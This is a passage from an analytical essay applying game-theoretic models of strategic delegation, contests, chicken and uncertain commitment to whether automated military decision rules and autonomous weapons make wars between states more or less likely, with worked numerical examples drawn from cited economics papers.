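Economists have applied delegation to war, with human leaders as the delegates. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) consider two countries that can either fight or agree on a payment to keep the peace, such as money, territory or some other concession. War costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction *G* of the loser's wealth.

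A leader's political bias, *B*, is the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A general who would receive 30 per cent of the spoils but owns 10 per cent of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses the way the country as a whole does. The gains can include glory or power as well as money.

Suppose each country's chance of winning is its share of their combined wealth. If no payment is possible, the leader of a country with wealth *w* wants war against a country with wealth *v* when

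(*B* − 1)*Gv* / (*v* + *w*) > *C*.

An unbiased leader (*B* = 1) never wants war under this rule, because the left side is zero. When the countries are equally rich, with *G* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.1, the condition becomes 0.2(*B* − 1) > 0.1, so a leader wants war if *B* is above 1.5.

Now suppose each country has wealth of 100 and can pay the other. An unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid a war, because a war would cost the country 10 on average. A leader with a bias of 3 will accept 10 to stay at peace. The table shows each country's average gain or loss, with Country 1's first.

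| | Country 2's leader has a bias of 1 | Country 2's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's leader has a bias of 1 | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Country 1's leader has a bias of 3 | 10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Jackson and Morelli call this a hawk-dove game, another name for chicken, and conclude that one country will choose a biased leader and the other will not. With their numbers, however, a country facing a biased leader loses 10 whether it pays or fights, which leaves a tie. A bias of 2.9 would break the tie, because the biased leader would accept about 9.7 and the other country would lose less by paying than by fighting.

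When countries can choose any level of bias, both may choose biased leaders. Jackson and Morelli prove that a peaceful equilibrium always exists if each side has some chance of winning. In every such equilibrium, neither leader has a bias below 1 and at least one has a bias above 1. With the same numbers, one country could choose a bias of 2 and the other 1.25, and the second would pay the first 5.

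In other equilibria, both countries choose extremely biased leaders and go to war. If both leaders have a bias of 4, each country loses 10 on average, and neither can do better by changing only its own leader. The other side's leader would demand 12.5 to keep the peace, which is more than the country would lose in the war. Both countries are then worse off than if they had chosen unbiased leaders. Jackson and Morelli find these equilibria less plausible, because a country would choose such a leader only if it expected its rival to do the same. If one country chose first, it would pick the highest bias that still avoided war.

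Uncertainty makes war more likely even if one country chooses first. In another of their examples, the spoils of war may be 40 or 60 per cent of the loser's wealth, and countries choose their leaders before they know which. If the first country chooses a leader with a bias of 3, it receives a payment of 10 when the spoils are small but ends up at war when they are large. A leader with a bias of 2 always keeps the peace but brings in only 5 when the spoils are small. The first country does better with a bias of 3 if the chance of small spoils is above 80 per cent, so at 90 per cent it accepts a one-in-ten risk of war. A government that fixes an automated rule years before a crisis faces the same kind of gamble.

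Jackson and Morelli attribute the wars in their model to countries choosing excessively aggressive agents. They say this makes the model closer to Fershtman and Judd's work than to theories in which negotiators commit themselves to excessive demands. The two models are similar, but in Fershtman and Judd's, owners with equal costs both choose aggressive managers whatever the other does, while in Jackson and Morelli's, a country facing a very warlike leader usually does better with an unbiased leader of its own.

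Programmers could build a bias of 3 into an automated system by making it count gains from war at three times their value to the country. But while a biased leader can accept a payment and stand down, the system can do so only if its programmers have specified in advance which concession will stop it. Otherwise, the government takes on a greater risk of war without being able to collect the payment. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments are impossible, an ordinary citizen always prefers an unbiased leader.

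*The accountability of politicians in international crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2022) models citizens who influence a leader's behaviour by deciding whether to keep the leader in office. If war would do great harm, citizens do best to punish backing down more than fighting. The other country then makes a better offer, and the two stay at peace. If war would do little harm, citizens should punish fighting more, to restrain a leader who does not bear all of that harm. Only one of the two countries in the model has voters who can shape its leader's incentives, so the model does not show what would happen if both did.

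### When the weapons themselves make war likelier

Autonomous weapons could also lead to war even if they don't commit a state to a course of action. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It identifies three ways such weapons might encourage an attack: they could improve the chance of success, reduce the economic cost of war and increase the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only a little to the incentive to attack.

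All three would work even if leaders made every decision themselves. In Jackson and Morelli's example with equal wealth, halving the cost of war lowers the bias at which a leader wants to fight from 1.5 to 1.25. If the cost stays the same but one side's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the threshold for that side's leader falls to about 1.08. Greater political benefits would instead raise the leader's bias.

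The dissertation treats commitment mainly as a remedy. It recommends that the United States use technology to improve its prospects in war and lower the cost of mobilising, so that rivals take its commitments more seriously. It also reports that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in a proposed scenario, and that moral arguments had the most influence.

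CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, applies the prisoner's dilemma and backward induction to autonomous weapons. It too emphasises other dangers, and argues that the weapons make states more willing to take risks, make their intentions harder to read and speed up decisions. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* focuses on how the weapons reduce what a state loses by using force, but predicts only a small effect on crises between equals, because where each side can do the other great damage, a state still has to risk something valuable to show that it is serious.

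Making war less costly can reduce what a state gains from a tougher commitment. In Jackson and Morelli's example, an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid a war, but only 5 if war costs half as much. A rival could then extract less by choosing a warlike leader, and that leader would cause a war at a bias of about 1.7 instead of 3.

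## Why the rival's reaction to toughness decides whether both lose

Whether a government gains more from a tough rule or a soft one depends on how its rival reacts. Economists developed a general test for this by studying firms that invest before they compete. Levin's *Extensive Form Games* (2002) derives the test in a few lines, building on Fudenberg and Tirole's *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984).

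### A test for one small step

Start from the no-automation baseline and let one state install a very slightly tougher rule. Its payoff changes by approximately

*h* × *s* × Δ*x*.

Δ*x* is the extra pressure the state applies because of the rule. The slope of the rival's best response, *s*, is how much the rival changes its own pressure for each extra unit it faces. *h* is the change in the state's payoff for each extra unit of pressure from the rival, and it is negative when that pressure harms the state.

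In the earlier illustration, each state's payoff was 30*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*), and leaders each applied 10 units of pressure for a payoff of 100. A toughness of 0.3 raises one state's pressure by 0.2 units, and the rival cuts its own by half as much. Each unit of the rival's pressure lowers the state's payoff by 10, so the formula gives −10 × −½ × 0.2, a gain of 1. The exact payoff is 100.98.

A small increase in the state's own pressure has almost no direct effect on its payoff, because its leaders had already chosen the best level. If the rival had stayed at 10 units, going from 10 to 10.2 would have lowered the state's payoff by only 0.04. The loss grows with the square of the step, so going to 15 would have lowered it by 25. The test therefore shows which way a state will want to move from the baseline, but not how far, and it can mislead about all-or-nothing commitments.

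Since *h* is negative and Δ*x* is positive, a slightly tougher rule benefits the state that adopts it only if *s* is negative. Actions are strategic substitutes, with a negative slope, when more toughness by one side makes less toughness the other's best response, and strategic complements, with a positive slope, when it makes more toughness the best response. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced these terms and showed that either pattern can arise whether firms compete on price or on quantity. Similarly, we cannot tell which pattern a crisis follows just from knowing that the two states compete by moving troops.

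### When the rival eases off

With a negative slope, two equal states both have a reason to toughen their rules, but neither gets the retreat it hoped for from the other. If both choose a toughness of 0.3, each applies 10.1 units and gets a payoff of 98.98. Almost all of the loss comes from the extra 0.1 units that the other state applies. Each government can still gain by toughening its rule a little more on its own, so both continue until each has a toughness of 6 and a payoff of 72.

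This conclusion holds only if the states are equal or nearly equal. A state with a large enough advantage can benefit even when both automate, like the low-cost firm that took most of the market from its rival.

### When the rival pushes back

Now suppose that each state's payoff is

6*x* − *x*²/2 + *xy*/2 − 9*y*.

Each unit of the rival's pressure subtracts 9 from a state's payoff, but the term *xy*/2 makes the state's own pressure more useful as the rival's rises. Soldiers on a border, for example, may be more useful when an army is on the other side. The numbers are again only illustrative. A state's best response is now 6 + *y*/2, so leaders add half a unit for every extra unit they expect to face. Without automation, each state applies 12 units and gets −36.

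A rule softened by 3 subtracts 3 units from that best response. If both states adopt such a rule, each applies 6 units and gets −18. The table shows the payoffs when either or both adopt one, with State 1's payoff first.

| | State 2 has no rule | State 2 softens by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 has no rule | −36, −36 | −22, −34 |
| State 1 softens by 3 | −34, −22 | −18, −18 |

Each state does better by softening, whatever the other does, so the incentives that trapped the firms' owners lead both states to a better outcome here. If the states could choose any degree of toughness or softness, rather than a single size of change, both would still choose to soften by 3. They could do better still by agreeing to apply no pressure, which would give each a payoff of 0.

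Fudenberg and Tirole call this kind of restraint the "puppy dog" ploy and call a firm that gains by looking aggressive a "top dog". Firms that compete on price usually have reason to behave like puppy dogs.

A government that misread the situation and toughened its rule by 3 would lower its payoff to −46. If both governments made the same mistake, each would get −54. When actions are complements, mutual automation can therefore do harm only if governments misjudge each other's reactions or adopt tough rules for another reason, such as speed.

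A soft rule has to bind as firmly as a tough one. When both states are applying 6 units, either state's leaders would like to override the rule and go up to 9, which would raise their payoff from −18 to −13.5. If each side expects the other to do this, both return to 12. A government might make its restraint more believable by keeping forces too far from the border to move them up in time.

### Contests where the slope is zero

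In some contests, a state gains nothing by becoming slightly tougher or slightly softer. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Economists call this a lottery contest, because spending is like buying tickets. If a state spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the state's expected payoff is 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, and its best response is 10√*y* − *y*.

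If leaders decide, each state spends 25 and has an expected payoff of 25. A state's best response is to spend 25 if its rival spends 25, but only 24 if its rival spends either 16 or 36. The best response peaks at the amount both states spend, so its slope there is zero. A state that committed itself to spending 36 would win 60 per cent of the time against a rival spending 24, but its expected payoff would fall to 24. Committing to 16 would also give it an expected payoff of 24.

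Unequal rivals react differently to each other's toughness. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that the favourite would commit to more effort than it would otherwise make, and the underdog to less. The favourite benefits from pushing harder because that discourages the underdog from competing. If the underdog pushes harder, the favourite will fight back to protect its lead, so the underdog does better by holding back.

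*A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests Between Groups* (Brandauer and Englmaier, 2006) applies this reasoning to two countries that each appoint a politician to compete on their behalf. The politician may value the prize more or less than the typical voter. A government could create the same difference with an automated system by changing the value of the prize in the system's goal.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog, and neither can program its system to value the prize at more than 200. Brandauer and Englmaier's formulas then give these results:

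| Who sets a rule | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Favourite only | 32.0 | 8.0 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
| Underdog only | 18.8 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| Both | 21.9 | 3.1 | 65.6 | 3.1 |

When both set rules, the favourite sets its value at the limit of 200 and the underdog sets its own at about 29. Total spending falls from 33 to 25, and the favourite gains at the underdog's expense. If only the underdog can set a rule, its restraint benefits both. Brandauer and Englmaier cite research by Oren, who found a similar imbalance in the dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, where high military spending on one side was matched by low spending on the other.

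When only the favourite can commit, total spending rises to 40 in the table. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. Favourites who moved first committed extra effort, underdogs often chose their best reply, and together the two sides used up more of the prize than theory predicts for a contest without commitment.

Even equal states may end up with unequal rules if both can make large changes. For a prize worth 100 to each, one government could program its system to value the prize at 200 and the other at about 67, and neither could then gain by changing only its own rule. The first would get 37.5 and the second 12.5. Brandauer and Englmaier show that many such equilibria exist, all with the same total spending, so between any two of them one state gains exactly what the other loses. If both systems valued the prize at 200, each state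 would spend 50 and gain nothing on average, but either government would then do better by lowering its own system's value.

### Fear of a surprise attack

Actions are often complements when both sides fear a surprise attack, as in a stag hunt. In their survey of the causes of war, Baliga and Sjöström show how a few aggressive governments can set off a war between governments that would all prefer peace.

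In the model, each of two states holds half of a territory and decides whether to attack. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 to each state and half is worth 0.55. War does 0.1 worth of damage to each side, and whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything. A state that attacks a peaceful neighbour can then expect 0.6, and the neighbour can expect 0.2. If both decide to attack, each is equally likely to strike first and can expect 0.4.

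Attacking also carries a political penalty, and each government knows only its own. Suppose every penalty from 0 to 0.18 is equally likely. Attacking a peaceful neighbour gains a government 0.05 before the penalty, so only the roughly 28 per cent of governments with a penalty below 0.05 would do it. If the neighbour is about to attack, every government would rather attack too.

Fear then spreads from the aggressive governments to the rest. A government that expects a 28 per cent chance of an attack will itself attack if its cost is below about 0.092, which is true of 51 per cent of governments. A 51 per cent chance of an attack makes 70 per cent want to attack, and the share keeps rising in this way to 86 per cent and soon to all of them. War is certain, although even the most aggressive government would have preferred mutual peace to mutual attack.

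Here a government would benefit from a softer rule. If it could visibly bind itself never to attack, a frightened neighbour would have no reason to strike first, and only the aggressive 28 per cent would still attack. The restrained state could expect about 0.45, compared with at most 0.4 in the certain war. If both states bound themselves, each would get 0.55.

Baliga and Sjöström consider a weaker form of restraint, in which a state that does not mobilise cannot attack. Each government learns its own political cost, then decides whether to mobilise. It can see whether the other has mobilised before it decides whether to attack. Governments with higher costs now hold back, even though an aggressive neighbour may take advantage of them. With the numbers above, the chance of war falls from certainty to about one half.

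### First moves and the cost of fighting

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) ask what determines whether fear or boldness drives a territorial crisis. In their model, a state can challenge its rival by giving its army an irrevocable order to cross the line and occupy more land, which is close to an automated rule. If only one state challenges, the other can give up the land or fight. If both challenge, they fight. The challenger may have a first-mover advantage, meaning a better chance of winning if the other side resists.

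A state that challenges its rival demands the most that the rival would give up rather than fight. Suppose that each state holds half the territory, and values its own half at 75 and the other half at 25. The table shows how much better off a state is if it challenges than if it holds back, leaving out the direct harm it suffers for challenging, such as sanctions.

| | Rival holds back | Rival also challenges |
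|---|---|---|
| No first-mover advantage, fighting costs 10 | 11.7 | 0 |
| First mover wins 80 per cent of the time, fighting costs 10 | 21.7 | 30 |
| First mover wins 80 per cent of the time, fighting costs 30 | 25 | 20 |

In the first row, a state has more reason to challenge a rival that holds back than one that is about to move, so actions are substitutes. A large first-mover advantage adds 10 to the gain from moving alone, because the challenger can demand more, but it adds 30 to the gain from challenging a rival that is about to move, because holding back becomes much more dangerous. Fear is then the stronger motive, and actions become complements. When the loss from fighting is 30, avoiding a fight matters more and actions are substitutes again.

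Baliga and Sjöström prove that, for equal states, actions are complements if the first-mover advantage is large and conflict does little enough damage, and substitutes otherwise. The proof assumes that each state cares more about keeping its own land than about gaining the same amount from its rival. If both sides regard the territory as indivisible, perhaps for national prestige, a first-mover advantage will not turn substitutes into complements. The result also concerns challenges that a rival can defuse by conceding. If the danger is instead a surprise attack that leads straight to war, actions can be complements even when war is very destructive.

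Automation could change both conditions. Weapons that act within seconds may increase the advantage of moving first, and weapons that spare soldiers' lives may reduce the losses from fighting. Both changes would make the two sides' actions more likely to be strategic complements, in which case governments have reason to prefer restraint. But governments may not recognise the change. Baliga and Sjöström recall that before the First World War, German and British planners believed the attacker had the advantage, although trench warfare had already given it to the defender.

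### Why a lower cost of conflict can help either way

As Baliga and Sjöström (2017) noted in an earlier draft of their paper, a state facing strategic substitutes can gain by handing its decisions to an agent who is less averse to conflict. With strategic complements, such an agent does not necessarily hurt the state. The agent makes the state look more threatening, but also makes it less willing to concede, so its rival has less to gain by challenging it.

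Suppose, in the second row of the table, one state builds a missile defence that cuts its own cost of fighting from 10 to 5. It will now surrender at most 40 per cent of the whole territory, down from about 43 per cent, and its rival's gain from a lone challenge falls from 21.7 to 20. The state is no more eager to challenge, since its cost of fighting has fallen by the same amount whether it moves first or second. Its rival becomes less aggressive, and because actions are complements, the state then has less reason for aggression too.

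The exception is a state that would give up all its land to avoid a fight. Slightly lowering its cost of conflict does not change what its rival can demand, but it does make the state more willing to challenge. If the two states' actions are strategic complements, the rival responds by becoming more aggressive, and the state ends up worse off than if it had not invested.

A much smaller loss from conflict can also turn strategic substitutes into complements, as the table's last two rows show. If missile defences on both sides reduced the loss from 30 to 10, showing strength would provoke a rival that it had previously deterred.

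### Rules that respond only to an attack

Supporters of automated deterrence can argue that the danger lies in rules that escalate without provocation, and that two states whose systems fight only when attacked should both be safer. The slope test does not rule this out, because it applies only to rules that raise a state's pressure whatever its rival does. A purely retaliatory rule does not change that pressure while the rival holds back.

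In the territorial example, suppose both states install a rule to fight any challenge, though their leaders would rather have conceded. With no first-mover advantage and a cost of 10, a state that challenges a peaceful rival now gets a war worth −35 to it, instead of the 11.7 it would have gained before. It has nothing to gain by challenging, even if it expects its rival to challenge too. If the direct cost of a challenge is small enough, the rules let both states keep what they have, when otherwise both would have been tempted to challenge and could have ended up at war.

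A large first-mover advantage makes the rules less effective, because they decide only how each side responds and leaders can still start the crisis. When the first mover wins 80 per cent of the time, challenging a rival that is certain to fight is worth −5, so a state that trusts its rival not to move first will hold back. But if the rival is about to move, challenging is worth 30 more than holding back. Before counting the direct cost of a challenge, a state would therefore do better to move first if it thought there was more than a one-in-seven chance that its rival would.

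Making a response certain is also different from making it more destructive. Baliga and Sjöström find that when leaders can still concede, a higher cost of conflict may make war more likely, because each side expects the other to give up more to avoid it. In the example without a first-mover advantage, raising the cost from 10 to 30 increases the gain from a lone challenge from 11.7 to 18.3. Further increases discourage challenges only once leaders would surrender everything. Baliga and Sjöström suggest this may explain why the Cold War had so many challenges and proxy wars. But if a rule makes resistance certain, raising the cost of war makes a challenge less attractive.

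The case for retaliatory rules therefore depends on the system being able to distinguish an attack from preparations for defence. If it responds to mobilisation, a frightened rival could start a war by trying to protect itself. Governments may still have a reason to set the trigger at mobilisation if striking first brings an advantage, because a state that waits to be attacked loses that advantage. Setting the trigger earlier brings the rule closer to an order to strike first.

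## Chicken: when both sides bind themselves to hold firm

The slope test covers small changes in toughness. A rule to hold firm whatever the rival does is a large change, usually studied with the game of chicken. In this game, each state can either yield or hold firm in a crisis. The payoffs are again illustrative, with State 1's listed first.

| | State 2 yields | State 2 holds firm |
|---|---|---|
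| State 1 yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 holds firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Actions here are strategic substitutes. The game has two pure equilibria, in which neither side chooses at random. State 1 holds firm and State 2 yields in one, and the roles are reversed in the other. The payoffs don't indicate which will occur, so each side tries to persuade its rival that the rival has the last choice. Baliga and Sjöström retell Schelling's story that Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. The visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union. "No," Khrushchev replied, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

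Leaders who cannot tell which side will yield may end up in the mixed equilibrium. If State 2 holds firm with probability *p*, State 1 gets 4(1 − *p*) by holding firm and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) by yielding. These payoffs are equal when *p* is 1/2. Each state then gets 2 on average, and both hold firm one time in four. Unless stated otherwise, this is the baseline without automation used below.

### Adding a rule to hold firm

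Now suppose that before the crisis, each government can install a rule to hold firm. Installing the rule doesn't lower its payoff, nobody can override it, and when the crisis comes each side knows whether the other has one. If only one state has a rule, the other's leaders will yield, because yielding gives them 1 and holding firm gives them 0. If both states have rules, both hold firm and each gets 0. If neither has one, the leaders play the crisis as before and can expect 2 each.

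| | State 2 does not automate | State 2 automates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 does not automate | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 automates | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The decision to automate is itself a game of chicken. If State 2 automates with probability *a*, State 1 gets 4(1 − *a*) by automating and *a* + 2(1 − *a*) by leaving the crisis to its leaders. The two payoffs are equal when *a* is 2/3, and each state then gets 4/3. Both automate, and so collide, in 4/9 of cases. Neither automates in 1/9 of cases, and their leaders collide in a quarter of those. The total chance of a collision is 17/36, or about 47 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the baseline.

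In the pure equilibria, however, only one state automates. It gets 4, its rival gets 1, and they never collide. The rival is worse off than in the baseline, but the crisis is safer than if leaders on both sides had handled it. When rules bind perfectly in chicken, both states end up worse off only if they fail to settle which of them will automate. This differs from the case of two firms with equal costs, where automation was bound to hurt both because each owner gained by delegating whatever the other did.

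States have sometimes settled a game of Chicken by openly committing themselves in different places. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union occupied Eastern Europe and American troops stayed in the West. According to Baliga and Sjöström, neither power could have withdrawn without a massive loss of reputation, and each conceded the other's half of the continent.

As in the generals' game, the harm also depends on what the leaders would have done without machines. If each state could have expected a payoff of *v* without them, the same calculation shows that each automates with probability (4 − *v*)/(5 − *v*) and gets a payoff of 4/(5 − *v*), which is less than *v* whenever *v* is between 1 and 4.

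| What leaders would do without automation | Each state's payoff | Chance that each automates | Payoff when both can automate | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 2 | 67% | 1.33 | 47% |
| Toss a coin to decide who yields | 2.5 | 60% | 1.60 | 36% |
| Both yield | 3 | 50% | 2 | 25% |

The last row is not an equilibrium in a single crisis, but leaders who expected many more crises might keep to it. They have the most to lose from automation, because it would bring back a risk they had learned to avoid.

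If everyone expects State 2 to yield because it backed down last time, State 2 has the stronger reason to automate, since a rule to hold firm would raise its payoff from 1 to 4. State 1 would gain nothing from such a rule except protection against State 2 automating. If both install rules, State 1 for protection and State 2 to reverse the usual result, they collide in a dispute that their leaders would have ended quietly.

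Johnson suggests, however, that if an outside mechanism creates the danger, a crisis may become less of a test of wills, and stepping back may damage a leader's reputation less. Suppose yielding to a machine is worth 1.5 instead of 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each state now automates 57 per cent of the time and gets about 1.7, and the chance of a collision is 37 per cent. The damage is smaller, but both states still get less than 2.

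### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling imagined a culture in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound by their word. If two people there haggle over a house, and each knows the worst terms the other would accept, the first to make a binding offer wins, because the other can only accept or reject it and will accept.

He then made them bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when he signs it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. By then the recipient may have signed an offer of his own. The house then goes unsold because each committed himself before he could know that the other had, even though neither misjudged the other's wishes or acted in anger.

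An automated rule also binds before the other side hears of it. If State 2 learns of State 1's rule in time, it will not install its own, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. The news is useless once State 2's own rule has taken effect. This can happen even when the governments act months apart, for example if State 1 installs its rule in March and State 2 installs its own in June, but State 2 doesn't learn of the first rule until July.

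Rival states have both bound themselves to hold firm without any machines. Baliga and Sjöström cite the war between China and India in October and November 1962. Both countries had been moving security forces into frontier regions where they had never jointly defined the border. Incidents followed, and India hardened its position after a serious clash near the Aksai Chin. The two countries ended up in a war that neither had wanted.

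In theory, rules that stay completely secret are less dangerous than rules that become known too late, because governments have little to gain by installing them. Massey (2014), in a thesis on commitment in bargaining, reasons that if an opponent cannot tell a real commitment from a bluff, one may as well bluff, and committing is a needless sacrifice. In chicken, a government with a rule that its rival will never detect is in the same position as one whose leaders have privately decided to hold firm. The first table therefore applies again, with a one-in-four chance of collision.

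A state that hopes to gain an advantage by cutting itself off from news of its rival's commitments has to do so before the rival commits. Schelling wrote that being "out of town" when the messenger arrives does no good if the threat already binds its sender. If both sides cut themselves off to gain this advantage, they are more likely to commit themselves before either learns that the other has done so.

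### The race to commit first

When the rules are visible, the first state to automate gets 4 and the second gets 1, so both have reason to hurry. Baliga and Sjöström mention a version of their own model in which each side has some chance of committing first and the other can then respond. They leave it out because it adds nothing to their results, but moving first makes a considerable difference in the chicken game used here.

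Suppose that when both states try to automate, there is a probability *x* that each commits to holding firm before seeing the other's rule. Otherwise, each is equally likely to finish first, and the slower state sees its rival's rule and yields. Each state's expected payoff is then 2.5(1 − *x*), compared with 1 for a state that stays out while its rival automates.

If the chance that the rules cross is above 60 per cent, racing against a determined rival is worth less than 1, and the choice is still a game of chicken. Between 20 and 60 per cent, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both get less than the baseline of 2. At 40 per cent, each gets 1.5. Neither government has misjudged its own interest, and an agreement to take turns would not keep either out of the race.

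If the chance that both states bind themselves is below 20 per cent, both race to commit first, and both do better on average than if they left the decision to their leaders, who would collide one time in four. At 10 per cent, each state's expected payoff is 2.25. Both gain because the race nearly always produces a clear winner and a clear loser. Good intelligence about a rival's systems is therefore more useful before the rules take effect than during the crisis.

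Schelling gave a military example of committing first. An army may begin an invasion with a small advance force that is too weak to win but has too much prestige at stake to withdraw. The army can then prepare its main force without much fear of a threat meant only to deter it. The defender's best response is to commit itself even earlier. Once it has, a threat against the defender cannot change its behaviour and can only make the disaster certain.

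But a rule written years ahead may apply to a dispute in which the rival has far more at stake than anyone expected and would rather fight than yield.

Schelling also offered a half-serious solution for two drivers who both claim the right of way. The first to become visibly insured against every loss wins, because he no longer has a reason to avoid an accident. The second cannot do the same because no company would then insure him. Rival states have no insurer to stop the second from binding itself too. Once one state has a rule in place, only fear of a collision keeps the other government from installing its own, and that fear can deter it only if it knows about the first rule.

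### Rules that may fail to bind

So far, we have assumed that every rule completely binds the state that adopts it. But a state may manage to override its rule, or a political commitment may turn out to be easier to escape than expected. Schelling observed that it is hard to foresee how much backing down will hurt a state. In a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote, he considers the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba while 15,000 Soviet troops stayed behind. Whether this was a defeat for Moscow or for Washington depended more on how people interpreted it than on the troops' military importance.

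Let *q* be the probability that a rule binds, independently for each state, and suppose both sides learn which rules have bound before their leaders act. With *q* at 0.5, the choice to automate looks like this:

| | State 2 does not automate | State 2 automates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 does not automate | 2, 2 | 1.5, 3 |
| State 1 automates | 3, 1.5 | 1.75, 1.75 |

Each state now does better by automating, whether or not the other does, and both end up with 1.75 instead of 2, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. A state that doesn't automate when its rival does gives up the chance of being the only one whose rule binds, and that chance is now large enough to outweigh the risk of collision.

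More generally, each state gets 2 + *q* − 3*q*² when both automate. If *q* is below 1/3, this is slightly more than 2, because the rules seldom collide and sometimes settle who will yield. If *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3, both states automate and each gets less than 2. Above 2/3, a rival's rule is reliable enough to deter a state from installing its own, and the game is chicken again.

Economists studied unreliable commitments long before anyone applied them to machines. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, formalises Schelling's tactic. Two people announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each then learns how much they would lose by backing down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises the surprising result that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

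Dutta finds the same in a version where both people learn both costs, and a numerical example shows why. Two negotiators are dividing a prize worth 1, and both intend to ask for half. Each has a 30 per cent chance of being unable to back down, and otherwise can do so without penalty. Suppose one of them demands almost everything instead. There is a 21 per cent chance that only this negotiator will be stuck, and then the other gives in. There is a 9 per cent chance that both will be stuck and get nothing. In the remaining 70 per cent of cases, the greedy negotiator can still accept half. The average is about 0.21 + 0.35, or 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 from asking for half, so the even split is unstable. In any uneven split, the person with the smaller share has even more to gain from demanding almost everything. The argument works as long as the chance of being stuck is below one half.

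The pattern differs when commitments are certain to hold. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, studied negotiators who can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. One party gets everything in the pure equilibria, while the two probably fail to agree in the only symmetric equilibrium. The following year, Ellingsen and Miettinen allowed commitments to fail. Baliga and Sjöström report that both negotiators then try to commit, and the chance of conflict is *q*².

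Miettinen and Perea (2010) explain the difference in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*. If a rival's commitment is certain to hold, a party does better to stay flexible and accept what is left than to give something up to make its own commitment. But an aggressive commitment leaves the other party so little that, if there is even a small chance it will fail, that party does better to commit too and gamble that only its own commitment will hold.

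### Choosing how much to demand

In the chicken table, yielding is worth 1 and a collision 0, so a state whose rival is bound by a rule to hold firm still does better by yielding. A government that can choose how much to demand will leave its rival less than 1. Baliga and Sjöström build this into a model of war, based on work by Crawford and by Ellingsen and Miettinen.

Two states each hold half of a territory worth 1. In the first stage, each decides whether to challenge the other, which means demanding a larger share and trying to commit itself to that demand. The attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. If neither attempt succeeds, the states keep their halves. If both succeed, they go to war. If only one succeeds, the other state can accept the demand or fight.

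A challenge might involve sending troops across a line, but a ceremony may be enough. In September 2022, Vladimir Putin held an elaborate ceremony to claim four regions of Ukraine, parts of which Ukrainian forces still controlled. Baliga and Sjöström count this as a successful commitment if giving up the claim would now be too damaging for him.

Suppose each state values territory in proportion to its size, has an even chance of winning a war and loses 0.3 by fighting one. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2, to each state. A state that has not committed itself will accept any demand that leaves it at least 0.2, so the largest acceptable demand is 0.8. As in the earlier territorial model, each state that challenges will demand 0.8.

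Now let *q* be 0.5. If both states try to commit, four cases are equally likely. A state gets 0.8 if only it succeeds, 0.2 if only its rival succeeds, 0.2 if both succeed and fight, and 0.5 if both fail, for an average of 0.425. If only one state tries, it averages 0.65 and its rival averages 0.35. The table doesn't deduct anything for the attempt itself.

| | State 2 does not try to commit | State 2 tries |
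|---|---|---|
| State 1 does not try to commit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| State 1 tries | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.425, 0.425 |

Against a passive rival, trying raises a state's payoff by 0.15. Against a rival that also tries, it raises it by 0.075. The outcome therefore depends on where *c* falls:

- If *c* is below 0.075, both states try whatever the other does. The chance of war is *q*², or 25 per cent.
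- If *c* is between 0.075 and 0.15, a state gains by trying only if its rival does not, and the game is chicken.
- If *c* is above 0.15, nobody tries and the states keep the peace.

With a cost of 0.05, each state gets 0.375 instead of 0.5. Both states would agree beforehand to make no attempt if they could, but Baliga and Sjöström assume they can't, following Schelling in treating such moves as part of the bargaining itself.

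In the middle range, again only one side tries to commit in each pure equilibrium. At a cost of 0.1, the state that tries gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.35. In the mixed equilibrium at that cost, each state tries two-thirds of the time and gets 0.4 on average, and they go to war in one case out of nine.

A state facing a rival's successful commitment gets 0.2 whether it gives in or has bound itself to fight. Its own commitment therefore matters only if the rival's attempt fails, in which case the state can win 0.3 of extra territory. Trying to commit gains 0.3*q* against a passive rival and 0.3*q*(1 − *q*) against one that also tries. These gains are the thresholds for *c*.

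| Chance that a commitment binds | Both try if the cost is below | Nobody tries if the cost is above | Chance of war if both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.075 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.027 | 0.27 | 81% |
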